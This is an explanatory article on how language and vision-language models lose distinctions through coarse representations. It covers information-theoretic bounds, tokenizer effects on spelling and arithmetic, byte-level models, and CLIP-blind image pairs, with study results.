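# How language models lose distinctions through coarse representations, and how to find the blind spots

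## What it means for a representation to lose information

A representation is what a system computes from an input and uses in later steps. It may be a sequence of tokens, a vector, a written summary or a single score. Language models compute several representations of a text before they produce a word, and the systems around them do the same with images, documents and people's preferences. Later steps usually work from the representation alone, so if two inputs have the same representation, or representations that later steps cannot distinguish, the system treats them alike, even if they call for different answers.

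A blind spot is a distinction that matters for a task but that a system's outputs consistently fail to reflect. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, explains how a code can produce a blind spot. It also shows that we can conclude little just from knowing that a code loses information.

### From text to prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, usually words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text up and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary. As a rule nothing disappears at this point. Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, describe tokenization as a map from characters to tokens that is typically injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Anyone can recover the original string by joining the pieces. (The reverse map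 is looser: "hell" plus "o" and "hel" plus "lo" both spell "hello", and the tokenizer has to pick one.)

The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector (a list of numbers) that is the same wherever the token occurs. "Bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank". The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. For every position, each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, from the vectors at that position and the ones before it, so the hidden states for "bank" differ between the two phrases.

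The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this last state alone drives the next-token prediction. The states at earlier positions affect the prediction only through their effect on that state.

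### Coarse-graining and what later steps cannot undo

Coarse-graining means mapping many distinct inputs to one code, or to codes that later steps cannot tell apart. In the exact case, where the inputs share one code, it divides the possible inputs into classes, one per code. This division is called a partition. A thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree puts 20.6 and 21.3 in the same class. Coarse-graining is not bad in itself. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) observes that the word "bird" covers thousands of species and still conveys that the animal has feathers and lays eggs.

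Some encodings involve chance, so the same input may receive any of several codes. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) treats such an encoding as a "soft" partition and gives a measure of how large its classes are. An average class holds 2^H(X|R) inputs, where H(X|R) is the uncertainty about the input X that remains once the code R is known. This uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a thousand equally likely messages share a code, the remaining uncertainty is about ten bits.

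Suppose now that two inputs x and x′ have the same code, r(x) = r(x′). Whatever function g a later step applies, g(r(x)) = g(r(x′)). Later steps can join classes together. They can never split one. A more general statement covers random steps and partial losses. Write Y for the thing the task asks about and Ŷ for the system's output, and let the mutual information I(Y; R) be the average number of bits by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, use as a standard first step in proofs of impossibility, then gives:

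I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X)

In words, no later step can restore information about Y that an earlier step destroyed.

The inequality requires the later step to depend on the input only through R. The embedding of "bank" merges two senses of the word, but the layers above can still separate them because they also draw on words like "river" or "savings". Likewise, a system that keeps the original document can reread it to recover what its summary left out.

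A later step can also add plausible detail of its own. Software that colours old photographs paints grass green because grass is usually green, even if the lawn in the photograph was brown with drought. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the general point that a channel may create new information, but none of it is about the earlier message.

How much a loss matters depends on the task. A code R is sufficient for Y when I(Y; R) = I(Y; X), meaning that the code is as informative about Y as the whole input. Suppose we draw a number at random from 1 to 100 and keep only its last digit. The digit is sufficient for determining whether the number is even, but it is useless for determining whether the number exceeds 50. Five of the numbers with any given last digit are above 50 and five are not, so a guess based on the digit is right only half the time. The code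 keeps 3.3 of the original 6.6 bits whichever question we ask, so that figure alone can't explain why the code is sufficient for one question and useless for the other.

*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example of the same mismatch. The input consists of two independent fair bits, B and C, and the only task is to predict B. The code stores C perfectly, along with a copy of B that is wrong with probability q. If q is 10%, the code carries about 1.53 bits of information about its input, but only 0.53 bits help predict B. The remaining bit describes C, which is irrelevant to the task.

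### Merged, barely separated and unused

A system can fail to reflect a distinction for three reasons, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different repairs.

Merged inputs have exactly the same representation. A twelve-hour clock face looks the same at seven in the morning and seven in the evening, so studying the hands can't settle which it is. The data-processing inequality applies in full here. But whether a code merges anything depends on which inputs can occur. Rounding to whole numbers merges 2.1 and 2.3 but loses nothing if every input is a whole number. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes this point about the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Several of its components are non-injective, yet the model as a whole can still be invertible over the restricted set of inputs it actually receives.

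Barely separated inputs have different representations, but the difference is too small to reliably survive rounding or noise, or to be detected by later steps. Similarly, the pointer on a kitchen scale rests at slightly different angles for letters of 49 and 51 grams, but hardly anyone could tell the angles apart. A theorem in *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026), a preprint on information leaks, shows that further processing cannot increase the total variation distance between two inputs' representations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. At a distance of 0.02, for example, the best possible judge, shown the representation of one of two equally likely inputs, names the right input 51% of the time.

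That result concerns noisy codes. If the codes are exact but close together, a later step can magnify the difference, as long as it does so before rounding or noise erases it.

An unused distinction is one that someone could recover from the representation but that the system's outputs do not reflect. For example, a milk carton has its best-before date on the side, but a cook who never turns it round pours fresh and stale milk alike. Classical information theory does not account for this case because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that does. It fixes the family of predictors a reader can use, and defines the usable information in R about Y as how much seeing R improves the best prediction of Y that this family can make.

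Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher. By Xu and colleagues' measure, the messages carry almost none until somebody decrypts them. They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, which is true for their measure, but the inequality still holds for Shannon's mutual information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started with only the rules and reached superhuman strength. On the classical account, its training produced almost no information, because the rules and the learning procedure are both short to write down. Finzi and colleagues reply that this account leaves out what a learner with limited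 computing power gains from working out the consequences.

A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a code has lost information, because the system may be unable to use information that the code still contains. Telling these cases apart requires testing both the representation and the output. If the code preserves a distinction that the system doesn't use, better training of the later steps can fix the problem. That training does nothing for inputs the code has merged, which need a different code or another look at the original. If the code barely separates the inputs, more numerical precision or a code that places them further apart may be enough.

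### How a shared code becomes a bias

Suppose a thousand equally likely messages share one code. The right answer is A for 900 of them and B for the other 100. The system receives only the code and must answer A or B. Since it cannot tell the messages apart, it can only choose how often to answer B, and that rate must be the same for every message.

| Rule | A messages right (of 900) | B messages right (of 100) | Overall |
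|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Answer B one time in ten, at random | 810 | 10 | 82% |
| Toss a fair coin | 450 | 50 | 50% |
| Always answer B | 0 | 100 | 10% |

Answering A every time gives the best overall score, 90%, but gets every B message wrong. Matching the true proportions, which may look fairer, lowers the overall score by eight points and gets only ten B messages right. In each row, the success rates on A and B add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. More training data would not help, because it would only confirm that A is the more likely answer.

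Losing information leads to bias when a system optimises its score, because the system then makes all the resulting errors in the same direction instead of some in each direction.

Here one can find the 10% floor by counting. Fano's inequality gives it from the remaining uncertainty alone, which helps where nobody can list the messages. In the form that Scarlett and Cevher state, with P for the probability of error and k for the number of possible answers, it reads:

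H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ h(P) + P · log₂(k − 1)

The function h(P) = P · log₂(1/P) + (1 − P) · log₂(1/(1 − P)) is the uncertainty of an event that happens with probability P. Someone who knows the guess Ŷ can resolve the remaining uncertainty in two stages. They first ask whether the guess was right, which accounts for the h(P) term. If it was wrong, which happens with probability P, they ask which of the other k − 1 answers was correct.

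With two answers, the second term is zero because log₂ 1 = 0. Someone who knows only the shared code faces a 90/10 split between the answers, which is an uncertainty of 0.469 bits. By the data-processing inequality, a guess based on the code cannot reduce that uncertainty. So h(P) must be at least 0.469, and the smallest P that satisfies this is 0.1. Scarlett and Cevher warn against using the better-known simplified form of the inequality when there are only two answers, because its bound is then below zero and excludes no value of P.

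Most of this is invisible in an average score. Suppose the system has nine more codes, each with a thousand messages that all need the same answer. Its overall score rises to 99%, but the same hundred messages still fail every time. If those messages all come from speakers of one dialect, or from patients with one rare condition, the system is useless to them. Scarlett and Cevher distinguish average performance from minimax performance, which is performance in the worst case. If the system is judged by its accuracy on whichever group it serves worse, the best rule for the shared code is a coin toss, which gets half of each group right. If missing a B does more than nine times the harm of missing an A, the best rule is to always answer B, and then 900 messages fail. Changing the standard changes which messages fail, but the system still can't tell the two groups apart.

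### Is some loss inevitable?

People often say that any model must lose something, and the claim runs together two arguments that deserve separate treatment.

The first argument is based on counting codes. Ten binary digits allow 1,024 codes, so if there are a million different inputs, at least one code must stand for 977 or more of them. With unlimited inputs, some code stands for infinitely many. This proves only that some inputs share a code, not which ones, whether they will ever occur, or whether anyone would want different answers for them. It also applies only when there are more inputs than codes. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length and exact arithmetic, different prompts almost surely end in different hidden states.

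The counting argument leaves open how large the loss must be. Soltanalian measures how far a finite summary must fall short of the full evidence if it has to serve every task with a finite list of options, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible loss. When the full evidence identifies an input from a countable set, such as the set of finite texts, the unavoidable shortfall is zero. A summary can give each of the most probable inputs its own code and assign all the rest to one shared code. With enough codes, the total probability of the rest can be made as small as one likes, and the average loss is no larger than that probability. When the evidence reveals a value from a continuous range in which every single value has probability zero, the shortfall is 1, so every finite summary fails almost completely at some task. The result for text limits only the average loss, which can hide failures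 on the rare inputs that share a code.

The second argument is that a code sufficient for one task may not be sufficient for another, as the last-digit example showed. Any code that merges two inputs cannot support the task of telling them apart. Tishby and colleagues give speech as an example. A transcript keeps the words while using far less information than the sound wave, so it is a sensible code for speech recognition, but it drops the features of the voice needed to identify the speaker.

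This proves that every code that merges distinct cases fails on some task, but not that anyone will ever set that task. Language models are more exposed to such failures than most systems because they are trained before the question is known, so they can't keep only the information it needs. According to Soltanalian, whether a finite code is enough depends on how much future tasks have in common. A finite code serves infinitely many tasks well if they all depend on a shared set of distinctions. But if each of infinitely many questions asks about its own independent coin toss, no finite code is enough, even though each question needs only one bit. He also proves that two families of tasks can be equally hard question by question and still require different amounts of stored information, so preparing for a whole set of easy questions may require storing a lot of information.

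Together, the two arguments show that a system with fewer codes than inputs must fail at some task. They don't show whether a particular model misses a particular distinction, which has to be checked case by case.

An ideal code would keep everything the task needs and nothing else, but according to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of the field, most probability distributions have no exact code of that kind. Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Shannon, instead trades size against error. One chooses a distortion function d, which measures how bad it is to replace an input with its code, and looks for the smallest I(X; R) that keeps the average distortion below a set limit. Choosing d already amounts to choosing which features matter. MP3 compression takes a similar approach, dropping frequencies that people mostly cannot hear.

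The information bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues replaces d with a target variable Y, such as the transcript or the speaker's name, and minimises I(X; R) − β · I(R; Y) over codes R. At β = 0, every input gets the same code. As β grows, the code keeps finer detail, but only detail that bears on Y.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning is Forgetting* that training a language model is compression of this kind, with the text that follows as the target. In OLMo2 7B, a model with openly available weights, they found that information about the following text rose first, and then information about the input slowly fell. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters had difficulty compressing late in training. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has been contested, because earlier studies of small networks found that the second phase can depend on which non-linear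 function the network uses, and that networks can generalise without that phase. Their own estimates use mostly single tokens and never more than four, because longer contexts recur too rarely to measure. A model that scores as near-optimal on this measure may still merge inputs whose differences seldom affect the next few words.

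## Tokenizers and the letters, accents and digits inside words

Most current tokenizers give different strings different token sequences, but the model receives only token numbers and has to learn from its training text which letters each number stands for. The best-known letter mistakes, such as counting two r's in "strawberry", occur with these tokenizers. Some older tokenizers, and some settings still in use, however, erase accents, capitals or whole words.

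### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, originally a method for compressing files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation systems. These systems typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle words outside it.

The method starts from single characters plus a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The designer chooses only how many joins to make.

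Sennrich and colleagues give a toy text that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair e-s occurs nine times, and no pair is more frequent, so the first join creates "es". The second creates "est", and the third attaches the end mark to it. The next two create "lo" and "low". After ten joins, the vocabulary has ten letters, the end mark and ten joined pieces, for a total of 21 symbols.

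Suppose the finished tokenizer now meets "lowest", a word that is not in the toy text. It splits the word into characters and repeats the joins in their original order (the dot is the end mark):

l o w e s t · → l o w es t · → l o w est · → l o w est· → lo w est· → low est·

If we number the symbols in order of creation, "low" is 16 and "est·" is 14, so the model receives 16, 14. The word "low" on its own becomes 20, because the ninth join attached the end mark to it. The numbers 16 and 20 don't show that both stand for the same three letters, or that either contains an "o". Anyone with the vocabulary list can look this up, but the model doesn't have the list. It has one vector for each number, and training adjusts those vectors only as far as this helps the model predict text.

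Tokenizer vocabularies usually hold between 30,000 and 300,000 tokens. Many current tokenizers start from bytes (the 256 values computers use to store text) instead of characters, so they can encode any string, including strings with scripts or symbols that never occurred in the training text.

### Tokenizers that do merge strings

Three common steps can give different strings the same code.

| Step | Two different inputs | What both become |
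|---|---|---|
| Lowercasing and removing accents | "Résumé" and "resume" | "resume" |
| Replacing unknown words | "takes warfarin" and "takes heparin" | "takes" and the unknown-word token |
| Unicode normalisation (NFKC) | "2⁵" and "25" | "25" |

The uncased version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, lowercases its input and strips the accents before splitting the text into tokens. This suits a search box, where people rarely type accents, but not a program that has to restore accents or recognise names by their capitals.

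Word-level tokenizers take the second step by giving every word outside their vocabulary the same token, as happens to both drug names in the example. Sennrich and colleagues measured the effect on translation from English to German. On the 1,168 test-set words absent from the training data, the system with a single unknown-word symbol scored zero on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The best byte-pair system scored 33.6%. A system that fell back on a dictionary scored 36.8%, so splitting words into subwords was not the only way to improve on the single symbol.

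The third step comes from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Its NFKC form replaces variants of a character with a plain equivalent. This turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so 2⁵, which equals 32, becomes 25. SentencePiece, a popular tokenizer package, applies a version of NFKC by default. A milder form, NFC, merges only different ways of storing the same visible character, such as "é" stored as one symbol or as "e" plus an accent, and this seldom matters.

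After any of these merges, the system can only infer the original from context. In "Please attach your resume", the last word is probably "résumé", but the system will get unusual cases wrong.

### Do tokens cause miscounting?

The popular explanation of the "strawberry" error is that the model never receives the letters. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". If the explanation is right, one might expect the way a tokenizer splits a word to predict whether a model miscounts its letters.

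Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, tested how well language models count and locate letters. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a text collection, balanced by length, and generated four kinds of question: how often a letter occurs, how many different letters the string has, where a letter first occurs, and where it last occurs. Seven models, all of which use byte-pair encoding, had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the string out first.

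The models averaged 77% on counting a given letter, 48% on counting different letters, 44% on finding the first occurrence and 32% on finding the last. GPT-4o did best, with 89% on counting and 71% overall.

Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of the word. When models counted a given letter, the average correlation was −0.05 with the number of tokens, which is close to zero, −0.21 with the length of the word, and −0.31 with the number of times the letter occurred. Models tended to fail when the letter occurred several times, regardless of how the tokenizer had split the word.

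This is good evidence against the narrow claim that an unlucky split causes the error. It's weaker evidence against the broad claim that tokens hide letters, because every model in the study reads tokens, which leaves no token-free model for comparison. If all tokens hide their letters about equally well, the number of tokens won't predict errors even if tokenization causes all of them.

The correlation with the true count doesn't show whether the models have access to the letters either. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a system without that access could answer "one" every time and would also be right on low counts and wrong on high ones. The models tended to undercount, as they would if they were guessing this way, although the bias varied a lot between them.

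Tokenization mattered more for finding letters. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the token containing the letter grew longer, with a correlation of about −0.25 in both tasks, stronger than for any other property. Uzan and Pinter conclude that long tokens obscure the positions of letters. The pattern is less clear across all seven models. For the first occurrence, the letter's position correlated more strongly with performance (−0.31) than its token's length did (−0.23).

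An experiment that changes the model's access to spelling is more informative than a correlation. Rabe and colleagues kept the tokenizer and added the spelling to the embeddings. They gave each of the first 16 bytes of a token its own vector, rotated by an amount that depends on the byte's position. They summed these vectors, scaled the sum to about the size of the ordinary token embedding, and averaged the two. They trained models with and without this change on the same data in the same order.

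At about 800 million parameters, the change raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Poor access to spelling therefore limits these models, but it isn't the only limit, since almost three quarters of the counts were still wrong. Both models scored zero at writing words backwards and tended to write them forwards instead. The change also lowered the loss on ordinary text by the same amount as 8% more computation would have.

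These are small models, and the strongest one in CharBench, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so neither set of scores describes the best models of 2026. Rabe and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that many models have improved on the standard "strawberry" question but that recent ones still get small variants of it wrong. They based this on a few examples rather than a benchmark. A current system can also count correctly by first spelling the word out or running code, without any better representation of the letters inside tokens.

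### Where the spelling becomes readable

Spelling a word out works because models are fairly good at it. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on single tokens of at least five lowercase letters. Given three examples, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of its tokens correctly, and the weakest model, Amber, spelled 59% correctly. But earlier studies found that models often fail to name a single letter at a given position.

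Hiraoka and Inui looked for spelling information by training probes, small networks that predict a given letter of a token from the model's internal vectors. They tested each probe on tokens it had not been trained on, so it could not rely on memorised spellings. The probes predicted the first letter more than 80% of the time from the embeddings of the three models with large vocabularies, but accuracy fell with every later letter. They were much less accurate with Amber's embeddings, even for the first letter.

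The probes could read the letters further up the network. Their accuracy rose in the early layers, dipped in the middle layers and then jumped at what Hiraoka and Inui call a "breakthrough" layer, about 45% of the way up in LLaMA3-8B. It was almost perfect in the last layers.

These readings come from a model that was spelling, though. To predict the third letter of "token", the probe read the hidden state after "t o", just before the model produced "k". Near the top of the network, that state has to favour "k" because "k" is the next output. The result shows where in the network a model assembles a letter it is about to write, but it doesn't show that the same letter is available when the task is to count.

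Spelling is mostly an unused distinction, in the terms of the previous section. A token determines its letters, and the model can produce them one by one, but it often fails to use them when it must answer in one step. Once the model has written the letters out, each is normally its own token, and the difficulty largely disappears.

### One word with several token sequences

Tokenizers also have the opposite fault of giving different codes to text that people consider the same. Rabe and colleagues count 11 tokens for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, which differ in capitals, spaces and punctuation. A model has to learn the spelling and meaning of each, and what it learns about one carries over to the others only if training brings their vectors together.

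Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, looked for errors that might result. They put 5% of the words in news articles (excluding very common ones) in brackets and told open models from four families to replace only the bracketed words. In over 11,000 trials, some outputs contained what they call phantom edits, in which the word stayed the same but its token numbers changed. "Unbelievable", for example, can be token 66917 or the sequence 602, 8145, 179086.

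They sort these cases into eight types. The most common involve spaces, because many vocabularies have one token for a word with a space before it and another for the same word without the space. In a further test on Gemma3-4B, 72% of phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token. Phantom edits occurred in both small and large models.

Ayoobi and colleagues interpret this as a reasoning failure in which the model treats a change of token as a change of word. The set-up also allows a simpler explanation, that some phantom edits are ordinary failures to replace the word. A word has a space before it in running text but not straight after an opening bracket, so a model that copied the word and merely added or dropped the bracket would also change the token number.

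As a partial remedy, the researchers blocked the token numbers that had produced phantom edits. The rate of phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5%, which follows almost directly from the blocking. Most models also left fewer words unchanged, which suggests that many models had a suitable replacement available but had given the copied word a higher probability.

### How digit groups affect arithmetic

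Tokenization can also obscure the place value of digits. A tokenizer that cuts numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left turns 9876 into "987" and "6", and 1234 into "123" and "4". Their sum, 11110, becomes "111" and "10". The model can't get "111" by adding "987" and "123". It has to work out the place value of every digit, and a token's place value depends on how many digits come after it. "123" stands for 1,230 in 1234 but 12,300 in 12345.

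Grouping the digits from the right removes the difficulty. The sum is then "9" and "876" plus "1" and "234". The right-hand groups add up to 1,110, so the model writes "110" and carries one. The left-hand groups and the carry give 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so the answer is "11" and "110", or 11,110.

Both groupings preserve every digit, so they carry the same information, but they require different calculations. Ayoobi and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that changing the grouping substantially shifts a model's accuracy and changes the kinds of errors it makes. One simple repair is to add commas, as in 9,876, which force the grouping from the right. Another, used by some tokenizers, is to give every digit its own token, though long numbers then take even more tokens.

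### Models that read bytes

A more thorough fix is to drop the learned vocabulary and give the model bytes. In English text, each letter is one byte. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models still have a tokenizer, with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary, although they are often called tokenizer-free.

The evidence most favourable to byte models comes from *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They trained byte and subword models of 200 million to 3 billion parameters on about the same amount of text and compared them on CUTE, a test of manipulating the letters and words of a text. The byte models scored between 99.2% and 99.9%, and the subword models between 69.9% and 80.8%. The smallest byte model beat a subword model 15 times its size. But the gap may not be due to bytes alone, because the byte models were also trained differently,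 with extra vectors for runs of several bytes and the first 30% of training spent on averaged groups of four bytes.

Earlier models did much worse. Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3, an open subword model from the Allen Institute for AI, into Bolmo. They compared Bolmo with three byte-level models that other teams had trained from scratch. GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems.

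| Model | Reads | CUTE | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | subwords | 56.9 | 73.1 | 37.5 |
| Bolmo 7B | bytes | 78.6 | 68.0 | 29.8 |
| TFree-Hat 7B | bytes | 54.2 | 60.7 | 10.9 |
| BLT 7B | bytes | 52.3 | 24.2 | 7.3 |
| EvaByte 6.5B | bytes | 50.8 | 36.7 | 17.3 |

All three earlier byte models scored below the subword model, Olmo 3, on the letter test, even though they received every letter. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 probably trained on far more text, and that more text can make up for reading tokens instead of bytes. Bolmo's training data also included exercises similar to CUTE, but Bolmo still scored higher than Olmo 3 after the researchers trained Olmo 3 further on the same data. Reading bytes seems to make letter skills easier to learn, but the model still needs training to learn them.

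*Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) supports this reading. Nearly all of its models scored above 90% on one version of CUTE after training on only 4 billion words. The paper attributes Bolmo's lower score to the fact that CUTE exercises made up only 0.04% of Bolmo's conversion data.

The main drawback of byte models is that they process about four times as many positions, because a subword token averages about four bytes. Wang and colleagues found that byte models had a lower loss than subword models with the same number of parameters, but subword models did better when training computation was equal. Passing text through a subword model's layers four times closed most of the gap in loss, which suggests that much of the byte models' general advantage comes from the extra computation.

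Those losses are in bits per byte. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this unit isn't neutral, though many researchers consider it so. An untrained byte model that gives all 256 values the same probability needs 8 bits per byte. One that does the same with the 49,152 tokens of Wang and colleagues' subword vocabulary needs 15.6 bits per token, or about 3.9 bits per byte at four bytes per token. Its loss is about half the byte model's, although neither model has learned anything. Among trained models with different tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks. The CUTE scores are therefore better evidence about letters than any comparison of losses.

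Several designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes inside the network. In H-Net, introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), a small encoder reads the bytes and a routing module divides them into chunks. The large main network processes the shorter sequence of chunks, and a decoder turns the result back into bytes. According to *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), two such stages, each shortening the text threefold, compress it about ninefold. H-Net's developers say that even the one-stage version outperforms standard tokenized models.

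In tests by Minixhofer and colleagues, the two H-Net models of roughly a billion parameters did worse on letters than the subword model OLMo 2 1B, scoring 17.4 and 24.2 on CUTE against its 27.5. Chunking moves the coarse step from the tokenizer into the network, where the spelling of a whole chunk may have to pass through a single vector. *Toppling the Hierarchy* found that more layers at the character level generally improved letter skills, and that the most important factor was applying attention, the operation that lets one position draw on others, to characters. But Bolmo also groups its bytes and still scored 78.6 on CUTE, so chunking doesn't rule out good spelling.

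Conversion has greatly reduced the training needed to produce byte models. Bolmo's conversion took less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. But Minixhofer and colleagues noted in December 2025 that all leading language models still used subword tokens.

Bytes identify letters, but they don't describe how letters look or sound. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues argue in *A Blind Spot for Large Language Models* that a model trained on text has almost no direct access to these properties. When they asked ChatGPT about Sumerian cuneiform, it often paired signs with descriptions that plainly did not match their shapes. A model can learn some of this from written descriptions, such as that "I" is a straight vertical line, but the byte for "I" doesn't encode its shape.

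## Image encoders that give different pictures nearly the same code

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures as well as text. Most such models combine a language model with an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors. The language model receives only those vectors, not the pixels. In 2024, researchers found pairs of plainly different photographs to which the most widely used encoder gave nearly the same code, and most models failed simple questions about the differences. The researchers attributed the failures to the encoder. Later experiments suggest that encoders often keep the detail needed to answer a question, and that the language model fails to use it.

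### From pixels to visual tokens

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how LLaVA, an open model from 2023, crops a picture to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. LLaVA's encoder, CLIP, computes a vector for each patch. A small network, the connector, converts each vector to the length of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes these "visual tokens" and the tokens of the question as one sequence.

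Some connectors also shorten the sequence. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, give the dimensions for three open models:

| Model | Encoder output (vectors × length) | Connector output | Change in total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 4 times as large |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 70% of the original |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 40% of the original |

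LLaVA's connector is large enough to preserve everything it receives. The other two compress the picture into fewer numbers and may or may not lose anything that matters. By the data-processing inequality, none of the three can restore a detail that the encoder has dropped.

### Why captions make for coarse codes

In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web. It has one encoder for images and one for text. Both encoders produce vectors in a shared space, where the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well a text fits a picture (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Is CLIP ideal?*). This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

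Training resembles a multiple-choice quiz. CLIP receives a batch of pictures with their captions and has to match each picture to its own caption. If s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, the loss for picture i is:

L(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls as the picture's vector moves towards its own caption's vector and away from the others. A corresponding term does the same for each caption.

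Suppose a photograph shows a dog facing left, and its caption is "my dog on the beach". To pick out this caption, the encoder only has to register a dog and a beach. The mirror image fits the caption equally well, so an encoder that gives both versions the same vector does just as well on this example. It can also ignore the number of shells in the sand or the height of the camera. Some captions do mention such details, and an encoder that keeps them does better on those examples, but people rarely mention which way their dog is facing.

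In information bottleneck terms, the caption is the target, and the image code may omit any detail that doesn't help predict the caption. CLIP's loss doesn't force the encoder to drop these details, so only testing can show which ones are missing.

According to a survey by Jina AI, a company that sells search models, most vision-language models reused CLIP for about two years after LLaVA, but by 2025 Google's SigLIP 2 had become a common choice. SigLIP 2 adds training on local detail, but the course slides *CLIP → SigLIP 2* (Xia and Liu, 2026) describe it as built on the same idea as CLIP, aligning pictures with text.

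### CLIP-blind pairs

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for what CLIP misses by comparing it with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. They searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2. CLIP's vectors for such a pair are less than about 18 degrees apart, while DINOv2's are more than 53 degrees apart.

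They then identified a visible difference within each pair and wrote a question about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model answers the question for each picture separately and gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right, so random guessing scores 25%.

People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above that, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% and the original LLaVA about 6%. A score as far below chance as 6% suggests that the model often gave the same answer to both pictures, since a model that always did so would get half of the questions right but none of the pairs.

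These scores date from late 2023. More recently, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on MMVP. Zhang ranked the questions by how much blurring the relevant part of the picture changed the model's output. The model got 15% of the questions wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive fifth. Small open models therefore still make many of these errors, but Zhang counted single questions, so his figures aren't comparable with the pair scores.

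Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to help sort the MMVP questions into nine visual patterns. They also tested CLIP-type encoders without a language model by having them match two short captions to the two pictures in a pair, with 15 pairs for each pattern.

| Pattern | Pairs matched by OpenAI's CLIP | Pairs matched by the best encoder tested |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 3 |
| Presence of specific features | 2 | 4 |
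| State and condition | 3 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 4 |
| Position and relation | 2 | 4 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 10 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 3 | 7 |
| Text in the picture | 1 | 2 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 8 |
| Total (of 135) | 26 | 53 |

The best encoder had more than twice as many parameters as CLIP and matched twice as many pairs. Some of that gain is probably because Tong and colleagues chose the original pairs for being close together under OpenAI's CLIP in particular. An encoder with five billion parameters matched only 45 pairs. Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data help only with colour and state.

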